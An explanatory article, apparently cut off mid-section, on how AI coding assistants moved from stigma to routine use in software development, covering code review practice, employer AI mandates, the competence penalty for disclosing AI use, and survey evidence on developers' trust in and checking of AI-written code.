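# AI coding assistants in professional software development: how the norms changed and what human oversight remains

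## What are AI coding assistants, and how was code checked before them?

An AI coding assistant is a tool that uses artificial intelligence to write, change or explain code. Most are built on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text, including code, by training on very large amounts of it. The simplest assistants complete a line that a programmer has started. The most capable take a request in plain English, edit many files, test the result and return a finished change. Professional developers began to adopt these tools in large numbers after 2021, and by 2026 the tools were in routine use in much of the industry.

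Software teams already had ways to catch mistakes when AI coding assistants arrived. One wrong line can stop a payment system or expose its customers' data, so many teams run automated tests on every change and have at least one colleague review it before it reaches users. Teams assumed that a person had written the code and could explain it. How much of this checking remains without such a person depends on what it involved and what it was for.

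### From a request to a release

A small change might start with customers of an online shop complaining that the checkout refuses discount codes typed in lowercase. A developer opens the shop's codebase, the shared collection of files that makes up the program, and works on a separate copy (a "branch") so that her work can't affect the live shop. She adds a line that converts whatever the customer types to capitals before the program looks up the discount code.

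Next she opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that she submits for checking before anyone accepts it. On GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many teams keep their code, a pull request is a web page. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page shows her description of the change, the discussion, the results of automated checks and a "diff", a line-by-line record of what she has added and removed.

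The automated checks start at once. Tests are small programs that run the software and compare the result with the expected one. For example, a test might enter the discount code SPRING10 and check that the price falls by ten per cent. Static analysis inspects the code for known kinds of error without running it. Both methods are quick, but they find only what somebody thought to look for.

The next step is code review, in which reviewers examine a proposed change before the team accepts it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine. The developer who wrote the change, or a piece of software, picks one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The developer replies and revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. In the shop's case, the reviewer remembers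 something that no test covers. Three years ago the company issued gift codes with small letters in them, and some customers still hold them. Turning every entry into capitals would make those codes fail. The developer rewrites the line so that the program ignores the difference between capital and small letters, and the tests run again.

Once the checks pass and the reviewer approves, the developer can merge the change, which means accepting it into the shared codebase. The change then reaches customers in a release, within minutes at some companies and after weeks at others. If the reviewer had forgotten the gift codes, the mistake would have become an escaped defect, an error that passes every check and reaches users. Some defects are also vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, such as a discount line that lets any visitor claim the staff rate.

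### Why teams adopted code review

Formal code review goes back to 1976, when Michael Fagan described code inspections at IBM. According to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), an inspection had six stages, from planning to follow-up, and could take up to three per cent of a project's total effort. Groups went through the code line by line in long meetings. Few organisations could sustain this, and a lighter version replaced it, in which a colleague reads the change on screen when time allows and types comments into a tool. *Modern Code Review*, a study of Google that drew on logs of 9 million reviewed changes, described this version as the norm across a wide range of open-source and industrial systems.

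Fagan's aim was to find defects. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), asked whether the lighter practice still served that aim at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 people at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions by hand. Programmers most often ranked finding defects as their first reason for code review (44%), closely followed by code improvement (39%), which means making code more readable or consistent, or removing unused code, without correcting errors. Far fewer ranked sharing knowledge (8%) or keeping the team aware of changes (9%) first.

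The comments differed from the survey results. Code improvement was the most common category, at 29% of comments, followed by questions and answers about what a change did and why. Defects came fourth, at 14%, and most of those were minor logic errors. Five of the 570 comments concerned security.

Counting comments is a crude way to measure the value of review, since one comment that prevents data loss matters more than fifty about naming. It also misses what reviewers learn without commenting, and only 12 comments dealt explicitly with sharing knowledge. The evidence for shared understanding comes more from the interviews, where all but one participant brought up learning even though the researchers hadn't asked about it. Managers also wanted review to ensure that nobody could change the product secretly. The finding has held up outside Microsoft. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy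 of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists better code and defect detection as the two main expected benefits, and also includes knowledge sharing and learning.

Bacchelli and Bird also offered an explanation for why reviewers found few serious defects. Programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding of the change than any other purpose of review, and reviewers often lack that understanding. About 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper. In the gift code example, a reviewer new to the shop would have seen a tidy, sensible line. Review also builds understanding, because people who read this year's changes are better able to catch next year's mistakes.

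Thirteen years later, Bird returned to the subject with Newman and other colleagues. They surveyed developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026, and 322 of them compared the purposes of review before and after AI began writing code. 62% agreed that reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed. Half found review less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% did not. They split almost evenly on whether review still helped them keep up with the codebase. These are impressions from a survey with a 9% response rate, but they suggest that the teaching side of review has suffered first.

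Before AI assistants, code review also kept pace with new code because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, a situation that the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls a happy accident. How much AI disrupts this balance depends on the type of assistant.

### Autocomplete, chat and agents

Autocomplete came first. As the developer types, the tool proposes the next line or a whole function, and she accepts it with a keystroke, edits it or keeps typing. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates an early version, Deep TabNine, to July 2019 and GitHub Copilot to June 2021. The developer of the discount-code fix would begin her line and the tool would finish it. She makes small, constant decisions while the surrounding code is fresh in her mind.

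Chat assistants followed with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The developer describes the problem in a separate window, receives a block of code with an explanation, and pastes the code into her own files. She has to copy and run the code herself, which at least gives her a chance to read it. But she may be adding forty lines at once without having done the reasoning that writing them would have required.

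A coding agent plans and carries out a task over many steps, editing files and running commands itself. Monperrus describes a loop in which the language model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running the tests, then uses the result to choose the next one, until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Programmers had built such loops by 2023, but the models of the time could not sustain them. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, the best model resolved 1.96% of tasks. By mid-2026 Monperrus put the leading agents above 80%. The two figures may come from different sets of tasks, so the size of the increase is approximate. With an agent, the developer can paste in the customers' complaint, work on something else, and come back to a pull request whose code the agent wrote, known as an agent-authored pull request.

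The term "agent" covers a wide range of practice, though. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole field into six levels by what the tool may do without permission and what a person still approves.

| Level | What the tool does | What a person approves | What the tool can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion | The line in progress |
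| 1 | Writes a fragment in answer to a request | Whether to copy the fragment in | That fragment |
| 2 | Proposes edits across many files | Each set of edits, shown as a diff | The codebase, after approval |
| 3 | Runs commands, tests and installations | Single commands or risky steps | The developer's machine and connected services |
| 4 | Plans, writes, tests and submits a change | The finished result | Shared systems and live products |
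| 5 | Starts maintenance work unprompted | The policies that bind the agent, and exceptions | Anything the policies allow |

Jha and colleagues single out the steps to levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the tool starts to act instead of only proposing, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has accepted any code. At level 4, the person stops following the work and sees only its outcome. The levels describe how a tool is used more than the tool itself, so a developer can use the same agent at level 2 in the morning, approving each edit, and at level 4 overnight.

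Developers have moved quickly from autocomplete toward agents. Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI. According to company data reported by InfoQ (2026), it had 2.5 times as many autocomplete users as agent users in March 2025, but twice as many agent users as autocomplete users about a year later. Cursor's customers use an AI-centred product, so the industry as a whole has probably moved less far.

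The far end is vibe coding, which means building software by instructing an AI and accepting the code without reading it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025. Many people, including Jha and colleagues, have since broadened it to cover any programming in plain language, which makes claims about "vibe-coded" software hard to compare.

### What "human oversight" of code can mean

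A company that says humans oversee its AI-written code may mean any of four arrangements, which protect against different problems.

The person who asked for the code may read it. Knowing what she wanted helps, but she is also the person most likely to share any misunderstanding behind the request. If nobody else reads the code, the change has had author-only review. Even that review can be superficial. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described asking an agent for a feature, trying a few functions and moving on without reading the code. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the underlying tendency to accept an automated system's output with less checking than it warrants.

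A second person may also read a code change. This review is independent if that person neither wrote the change nor asked an AI to write it. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a project requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked Copilot for the change does not count, and another reviewer has to approve it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agent-authored pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the requester counts as a reviewer, but less if the requester counts as the author.

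A person may decide which automated checks a change must pass without ever looking at the change. This oversight scales well, but it is only as good as the checks, which agents now also write. In *Harness engineering* (2026), Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI reported that a team there had built a product in five months without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's agent Codex produced everything, including the tests and the configuration of the checks, a division of labour Lopopolo sums up as "Humans steer. Agents execute." People who work this way control the checks only to the extent that they specify or verify what the tests establish. The checks they choose can also include an AI reviewer, a tool that examines a proposed change and comments on it or approves it. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able since September 2026 to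 let an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer count toward the number that a project requires. The setting is off by default, but where it is on, a change may be approved without any person having approved it.

Finally, a named person may be accountable for the result, regardless of who or what wrote and read the code. Even Monperrus, who wants agents to replace most human review, would keep human approval for regulated code where someone must be legally accountable.

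The discount-code fix shows how a change can receive some of these forms of oversight without the others. Suppose the developer hands the complaint to an agent, which writes the capital-letters line and a test for it. She skims the agent's summary and never opens the diff. The company requires all tests to pass and accepts an AI reviewer's approval. The tests pass, the AI reviewer approves, and she merges the change under her own name. A person chose the checks and a person is accountable for the outcome, but no human has read the line, and the old gift codes stop working. If the company instead requires independent review by a human, the colleague with the long memory reads the diff and catches the mistake, even though the developer still hasn't read the code.

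Real projects also mix these arrangements. In 2025 Sasha Levin, a developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), revealed in a talk that a patch released in version 6.15 under Levin's name had been written entirely by a language model, including the note describing it. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, reported that Levin had reviewed the patch. So the person who requested the code had read it and was named as responsible for it, which isn't true of many changes. Even so, Corbet (2025) wrote that the report of the talk arguably set off that summer's debate among kernel developers over language models.

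## How did writing code with AI go from stigma to routine?

By the time kernel developers argued over Levin's patch in 2025, most respondents to the best-known annual survey of programmers used AI tools, and some employers had begun to require them. Four years earlier, almost nobody had such a tool, and the first objections were about copyright.

### Licences and wrong answers, 2021–2022

GitHub launched Copilot on 29 June 2021 as a "technical preview", a trial with limited places (GitHub, 2021). The company described it as an "AI pair programmer" that would save developers from searching the internet for answers. Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model with the same name as the company's later coding agent. GitHub said Codex was much better at code than GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, partly because its training data had a far higher concentration of public source code.

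Many programmers who had published that code wrote to the Free Software Foundation to ask whether this was legal. The foundation, a charity that campaigns for software anyone may study, change and share, offered $500 on 28 July for each paper it published on the subject. Robertson (2021), in *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot*, explained that the foundation had already judged the tool itself "unacceptable and unjust", because users had to run proprietary software and depend on a remote service. The training raised harder questions. Much free software carries the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone reuse the code but requires them to pass on the same freedoms with any program they distribute that contains it. The foundation asked whether training on such code infringed copyright, how likely Copilot was to reproduce it in breach of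 the licence, and how the copyright holder would find out.

The other worry was quality. Marzouk reports in *GitHub Copilot is an AI tool* that the model solved its test problems 43% of the time on the first try and 57% of the time when it had ten attempts. A programmer who accepted the first suggestion unread would have been wrong more often than right on problems like those, so there was a good practical reason to read it. The trial ended on 21 June 2022, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (2022).

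A bad suggestion from Copilot wasted the time of the person who had asked for it, but ChatGPT made it easy to waste other people's time. In December 2022 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators' explanation that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". Users had posted thousands of such answers, and ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reports that volunteers often had to read an answer in detail, with some knowledge of the subject, to see that it was bad. The moderators therefore banned all ChatGPT answers, and could punish a user for posting one even if it would otherwise have been acceptable.

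Python developers considered doing the same on their forum. In the thread *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, one participant called ChatGPT "entirely inappropriate as a means of constructing code" because it had no concept of correctness, and 17 readers marked their approval. That is a tiny sample, but it illustrates attitudes at the time. The objection was to a machine writing code at all, whatever a person did with the code afterwards.

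### Company bans, 2023

Employers feared instead that their secrets would leak. At the start of May 2023, Samsung told staff in one of its biggest divisions about a new policy against such tools. The Japan Times (2023), citing a memo seen by Bloomberg, reported that Samsung engineers had accidentally leaked internal source code in April by uploading it to ChatGPT. Samsung worried that outside companies would store such data on their own servers, where it would be hard to retrieve or delete. In an internal survey, 65% of respondents considered these services a security risk. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, added that staff who misused the tools risked "termination".

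Later that month, Apple restricted ChatGPT for some workers and asked employees not to use GitHub Copilot, again because it feared they would upload confidential information (Fortune, 2023, citing the Wall Street Journal). A company can solve that problem without changing its view of AI-written code, for example by running the model on its own systems or signing a contract that keeps its data private.

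Apple had reversed course by May 2025. MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Anthropic for Claude-Powered AI Coding Platform* (2025) described a new internal version of Xcode, Apple's program for building software for its devices, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model built in. Bloomberg's account, which MacRumors relayed, suggests that besides its concerns about confidentiality, Apple had hesitated to use AI for software that its customers would run, and that better models had made it more comfortable doing so.

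### Vibe coding gets a name, February 2025

Karpathy posted about vibe coding on X on 2 February 2025, according to a message to a linguistics mailing list, *Word: vibecoding, vibe coding*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the text on a blog four days later. Karpathy described dictating requests to Cursor's AI, accepting every change ("I don't read the diffs anymore") and pasting error messages back without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, Karpathy worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. As the code grew, Karpathy could no longer easily understand it, but thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

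People had accepted code without reading it before, but now a famous programmer had cheerfully admitted to it and named it "vibe coding". Other enthusiasts replied quickly. In comments for an article that March, Willison (2025) called vibe coding fun and useful for prototypes, but said it failed to produce maintainable code for real products, where developers are accountable for work that carries their name. He accepted AI-written code as long as a person could answer for it. Members of the Python forum would hardly have recognised this position two years earlier.

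### From permission to instruction

In late March 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which sells software for online shops, sent staff a memo headed "Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify". He soon made it public because, according to its introduction, somebody was already leaking it. Lütke called using AI effectively "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify" (Willison, 2025). He wrote that opting out was not feasible, and that Shopify would add questions about AI use to performance and peer reviews. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO*, the memo also required AI in the prototyping phase of every project. Teams had to show that AI could not do a job before they could recruit a person for it (Nolan, 2025).

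Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, went further that summer. It had bought licences for GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, gave engineers a week to start using them. Shibu (2025), in *Coinbase’s CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn’t Adopt AI Tools*, reports that Armstrong called those who had not started to a Saturday meeting and fired those who had no good reason for not using the tools.

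Large employers then made AI use part of performance reviews. In November 2025 Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that results achieved with AI would become a "core expectation" in reviews, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Some Meta teams also had numerical targets. According to People Matters, central product teams had a goal for late 2025 of using agents to support 55% of code changes, and a division that builds AI infrastructure had targets of 50% to 80% AI-assisted coding. It was unclear whether these targets directly affected anyone's review.

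In China the link was sometimes explicit. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on AI use in performance reviews, describes an internet company in Shenzhen that requires AI to generate more than 80% of each programmer's code. Anyone who falls short gets a lower quarterly assessment. A developer there told Huxiu that programmers constantly post screenshots in the monitoring system's support group, demanding to know why it counted code they wrote with AI as handwritten.

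Other employers counted tokens, the small chunks of text in which language models read and write and by which AI companies usually charge. A Meta employee built "Claudeonomics", a ranking of more than 85,000 colleagues by token use. *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a second-hand account from Huxiu, reports that the ranking recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. About 281 billion came from the top user alone, or some 9 billion a day, far more than anyone could read. The ranking closed two days after it became public. The same article reports that 26 employees have sued Meta, alleging that it used token counts and AI activity in choosing whom to lay off in May 2026, and that the count kept running while people were on medical or parental leave.

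Token counts are easy to inflate, and staff at several companies did so, a habit that became known as "tokenmaxxing". Amazon closed its own leaderboard in 2026. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*. In October Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that AI remains central to the job under the new text but usage is not the goal. Amazon has not given up the metrics, however, according to Tilo (2026) in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. Cost has led other employers to rethink pushing staff to use more AI, as The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported in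 July. But some workplaces still require a set number of tokens or a set amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report summarised in November by Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

These measures largely leave out human oversight. An engineer who spends an afternoon reading an agent's work line by line adds little or nothing to the token count or the share of code written by AI, while starting three more agents adds a great deal to both.

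### Agents become ordinary, 2026

In early February 2026, Apple added support for coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to the public version of Xcode, which developers use to build software for its devices (Tarre, 2026, *Apple brings agentic coding to Xcode with Claude, Codex*). Less than three years earlier, Apple had warned its staff against using Copilot. In its presentation of the new feature, Apple says that Xcode "works autonomously toward your goal" and that developers can download either agent with a click. The presenter describes the result as "a great first draft, ready to review and refine".

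Survey figures suggest that developers had already started to switch to agents. When Stack Overflow first asked about agents in 2025, 31% of respondents used them at work. In a late April 2026 poll, the figure was 59%, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*. Most of the growth was in daily use, which rose from 14% to 37%. By the main 2026 survey, coding agents (66%) had narrowly overtaken chatbots (63%) among people who use AI, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

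Calling agents the default still slightly overstates their use. In April, 41% of respondents used no agent at work, and half of those used no AI tools at all. The share using no AI tools had grown from 14% in 2025 to 21%, while the share using only non-autonomous AI tools fell from 37% to 16% and the share planning to try agents fell from 17% to 4%. Most of the people who left those two shrinking groups seem to have started using agents, but some seem to have moved to using no AI. However, the two surveys did not follow the same people, and the April poll had only about 1,100 respondents, so the rise in people using no AI may just reflect who answered.

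### What the adoption figures count

Most articles quote Stack Overflow's longer series. In *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rises from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The 2026 figure of 73% does not continue this series because it measures something different.

| Survey | Result | Share of whom | Limit on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
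| 2023 | 44% use AI tools | Survey respondents | First year of the question |
| 2024 | 62% use AI tools | Survey respondents | Comparable with 2023 |
| 2025 | 79% use AI tools | Survey respondents | New question about frequency; any use counts as "yes" |
| 2025 | 31% use agents at work | Survey respondents | First year of the question |
| April 2026 poll | 59% use agents at work | About 1,100 developers and other professionals | Separate and much smaller sample |
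| 2026 | 73% use them daily | Only people who use coding assistants or agents | Leaves out everyone who uses neither |

The question changed in 2025, and that alone could have raised the total. Someone who tries a chatbot every other month might answer "no" to "Do you use AI tools?" but would tick "monthly or infrequently" if the form offered it. In 2025 almost half of all respondents used AI tools daily. The 2026 figure of 73% is higher partly because it excludes non-users, so comparing the two doesn't show how much daily use grew.

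Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) states that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, but this figure may cover only daily users. The company's chart of hours shows 26% for one to two hours, 24% for two to four and 31% for four or more, which adds up to about the same total. However, its summary of the results describes the heaviest group as a third of *daily users*. If the whole chart covers only daily users, the share among all developers is lower than 80%.

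All of these people chose to take part. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which republishes the series for professional developers only, warns that respondents may not represent developers worldwide. It is hard to say which way this skews the results. People who are excited about AI may be more willing to fill in a long survey about technology, but some of the heaviest AI users may never see the invitation, since 64% of respondents in 2026 said they visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions. Many who start the survey also skip the AI questions. In 2026 the survey received 30,903 responses, but only 14,428 people answered the question about their attitude to AI. The share of respondents who work alone also rose from 4% to 10% in a year. Stack Overflow credits agents with making solo work easier, but a change in who answered the survey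 could also explain the increase.

Surveys may somewhat overstate how many developers use AI. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports usage logs from a large technology company that installed its own AI coding assistant on every work computer. Only 41% of 28,698 software engineers used it even once during 2024, whereas 62% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey that year said they used AI tools. The engineers may have preferred other tools, and one company is weak evidence about the industry. Even if the survey figures are somewhat high, AI use has clearly grown.

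### Choice and pressure

Employers probably didn't drive most of the early growth. Use of AI tools rose by 18 percentage points between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, before Lütke's memo and while the best-known corporate policies were bans. Developers evidently took up the tools because they found them useful, or at least wanted to find out whether they were.

Between 2024 and 2025 use rose by another 17 points, but the share of respondents with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 72% to 60%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 6% to 20%. Pressure from employers would explain why use rose as approval fell, but so would experience, since people tend to like a tool less once they have had to fix its mistakes. Stack Overflow also redesigned parts of the survey between those years, so some of the fall in approval may be due to the redesign. In 2026 the favourable share recovered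 slightly to 62%, and was 71% among daily users.

Adaptavist, a software services company, asked 1,000 developers in five countries about pressure to use AI. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 52% use AI more often than they need to because their employer expects it. About 47% believe their employer judges them on how much they use AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 37% worry that they could lose their job if they don't use it. These results come from a company with services to sell, and the headline is broader than the finding, since developers who use AI more than necessary may still want to use it a good deal. The survey does support the narrower claim that pressure adds to the amount of use, at least for about half of developers.

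Giving developers a tool does not ensure that they use it. At the company in Çıtak's account, the assistant was free, already installed and heavily promoted, but most engineers did not use it in the first year. Kapani (2026), in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, found a similar gap much later and with a better tool. In that case, 78% had adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but only 50% used it daily. So most developers probably started using AI tools by choice, and since 2025 employers have probably had more influence over how much and how visibly they use them.

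### The competence penalty

One explanation for why so many engineers didn't use a free tool is that they feared looking incompetent, and an experiment suggests that the fear had some basis. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same short piece of Python code and told them that another engineer had written it, either with or without AI assistance. The researchers also varied whether the supposed author was a man or a woman. They had registered their plan in advance, which limits the scope for selecting favourable results afterwards. All the participants worked for the same company, according to an excerpt in Machine Learning Times.

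Engineers rated the competence of the code's author at 6.80 on an 11-point scale when they believed that no AI was involved and at 6.18 when they believed it was, a drop of 9%. Çıtak gives the effect size as 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. If one rating were drawn at random from each group, the supposed AI user would have the lower one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no penalty. Ratings of the code itself differed little (7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it), and chance could easily produce that difference.

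The penalty was about twice as large for women (0.83 points) as for men (0.41). News reports emphasized this difference, and Tech Monitor gave the penalties as 13% and 6%. The difference is less certain than the overall result. On the published figures, it is only about 1.7 times its standard error, and researchers usually want a ratio of about two before they rule out chance.

Engineers who had not adopted the company's AI assistant rated supposed AI users 0.90 points lower, while those who had adopted it imposed no significant penalty. If using the tools removes the prejudice, it should have faded as use spread, and few engineers would still hold it by 2026. But the adopters were not a random group, and they may have thought well of AI users before adopting the assistant. In that case, engineers who were required to use the tools could still be prejudiced.

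In a separate survey, the researchers asked 919 engineers how far they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding if the manager knew they used AI. Adoption was 61% among those who expected hardly any penalty and 33% among those who expected a substantial one, though the survey can't show that fear of judgement caused the lower use. Most engineers weren't very afraid. The average answer was below 2 on a 7-point scale for both men and women, so much of the non-use may have had other causes, such as a tool that wasn't yet good enough to be worth using.

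The penalty extends beyond programmers. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces a summary of four experiments by Reif and colleagues, with over 4,400 participants, in which people judged users of AI tools to be less competent and less motivated. The Next Web reports that Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University combined 13 studies across many jobs and found that managers consistently rated work lower once staff admitted that a chatbot had helped. Riedl attributes this to managers assuming that the machine did most of the work unless told otherwise. Workers could largely avoid the penalty by keeping control of the core task and explaining exactly what they had done.

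### Hidden use and pretended use

There is good evidence that workers are penalized for disclosing AI use, which gives them a reason to hide it, but much less evidence of how often they do. In an experiment by Atlassian, which makes software for workplace teams, nearly 1,000 US office workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if that colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the output was the same. Yet about three in four workers told Atlassian that they were open about their AI use with managers and peers, which would leave at most a quarter who keep quiet. The true share may be higher, since people who hide their AI use at work may also hide it in a survey.

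The evidence from developers is anecdotal. The Next Web reports that Deepak, an IT developer at a large firm in India, began crediting coding agents openly. Managers came to assume that AI had done all of Deepak's good work, and Deepak thinks this delayed a promotion. Thomas Prommer, an engineering executive at Adidas, required engineers to label AI contributions. They responded by avoiding AI, because they did not want their best work "footnoted as 'cowritten by Claude'". Prommer had more success when he credited the outcome and ignored the tool.

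Reviewers can use labels to decide where to look when checking AI-written code. OpenHands, an open-source coding platform, marks AI-written lines for this purpose. But if authors get less credit for labeled code, they will leave the labels off when they can, which makes closer checking harder.

Employers' targets for AI use, by contrast, encourage developers to exaggerate it. The programmers in Shenzhen complained that a system had failed to recognise their code as AI-written. According to the same Huxiu article, some Chinese office workers pass off proposals they wrote themselves as AI output because their managers won't approve them otherwise. A developer in 2026 may have reasons to understate AI use to one audience and exaggerate it to another, so neither self-reports nor labels reliably show how much code AI wrote.

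### What developers object to now

The blanket objection of 2022 has lost most of its force. Developers can't easily look down on colleagues for using AI tools when most of them use the tools themselves, and an employer that fires engineers for not using them has reversed the old stigma. Some stigma remains over credit, as Deepak's story suggests.

The sharper complaints are now about code that its author leaves unread or unfinished for someone else to deal with. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found engineers having to help colleagues who had vibe coded incomplete software. It also reports that low-quality AI submissions are draining core developers' time on some open-source projects. Stack Overflow's moderators had much the same complaint in 2022, when volunteers had to study thousands of answers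 that other people had generated in moments. The moderators banned the tool, while Willison's rule of March 2025 makes developers answer for what they submit, however they produced it.

It is hard to tell how widely developers share that view. The evidence consists of interviews, complaints and the opinions of prominent programmers, and nobody in the competence-penalty experiment judged an author who hadn't read the code. The norm is also much harder to enforce than a ban, because a reviewer can often guess that an AI wrote a change but may be unable to tell whether the person submitting it has read it.

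## Do developers trust AI-written code, and do they say they check it?

Much of the evidence about whether developers check AI-written code comes from surveys, because a reviewer often can't tell whether a colleague has read the code they submit. Surveys by Stack Overflow and several companies that sell programming tools have headline results that seem to contradict one another, mostly because the questions are worded differently. Depending on the survey, trust in AI output is rare or almost universal, and half of developers or more than four fifths say they check the code.

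### Trust fell in 2025

In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, 43% of developers said they trusted the accuracy of AI tools. In 2025, 33% trusted it (Rowe, 2025, *Survey*) and 46% distrusted it (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) opens by contrasting this fall in trust with the rise in use over the same year. Other trust figures also circulate, including a fall from 40% to 29%, probably because people have counted different groups of respondents.

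Some of the fall in trust may come from a change in the questionnaire. In its 2026 retrospective, Stack Overflow says that adding a neutral option in 2025 redistributed the answers. A neutral option should mostly attract people with mild views, and the results for students fit that pattern. The share of students who somewhat trusted AI output fell from 44.9% to 31.3%, while the share who highly trusted it rose slightly, from 4.2% to 6.1%. But the share of students who were positive about how well AI handles complex work also fell, from 41.5% to 33.7%, and developers in general came to like AI tools less that year. Trust probably fell, though perhaps by less than ten points.

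Survey results also depend on where respondents live. In 2025, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 41% in Ukraine and 31% in Italy, according to Stack Overflow's press release. A survey with a larger share of respondents from India would show higher trust even if nobody had changed their mind.

### The jump from 31% to 87%

Stack Overflow (2026) reported that more than 87% of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI output, which it called a huge increase from 31% in 2025. The two figures come from different questions. In 2025 people rated how much they trusted or distrusted AI tools, while in 2026 the 14,304 people who answered chose a statement about when they trusted the output.

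| Answer in 2026 | Respondents | Share | Part of the 87%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 6,872 | 48.0% | Yes |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% | Yes |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% | Yes |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 949 | 6.6% | Yes |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% | No |
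| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 74 | 0.5% | No |

Nearly half of the respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. A developer who thinks AI is wrong half the time could honestly choose that answer, but might well have reported distrust in 2025. The new list of answers has no neutral option, and its only negative option is for people who distrust AI for most of their work.

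A comparison showing a fall in trust would be no better than Stack Overflow's. It would set the 23% of respondents who chose one of the two answers about trusting AI for "many tasks" against the 33% who trusted its accuracy a year earlier. The company's summary adds to the confusion by combining two separate answers in its statement that 48% trust AI only for low-risk, easily verifiable tasks.

In the 2026 survey, about one respondent in 15 trusts AI output for important work decisions, and most of the others attach a condition. Respondents seem similarly cautious in their choice of tasks. According to Stack Overflow's summary of the survey, 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

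A question that Stack Overflow asked twice provides better evidence that confidence has grown. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that concerns about accuracy were a barrier to using agents fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the April 2026 poll. For security concerns, the share fell from 56% to 44%. The April sample was small, so these changes are only suggestive.

To show how people verify AI output, Stack Overflow also reports that 93% think it at least somewhat important for an AI to cite its sources. That figure measures a preference, and people can want citations without checking them. When Stack Overflow asked about visits to its own site, 16% said they came more often to check the source of an AI answer.

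### Sonar: who always checks?

The most quoted figures on checking AI-written code come from Sonar, which sells the static analysis tool SonarQube. In October 2025 it surveyed 1,149 technology workers who had used AI at work in the previous year. Some of them came from Sonar's own user community, according to its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*

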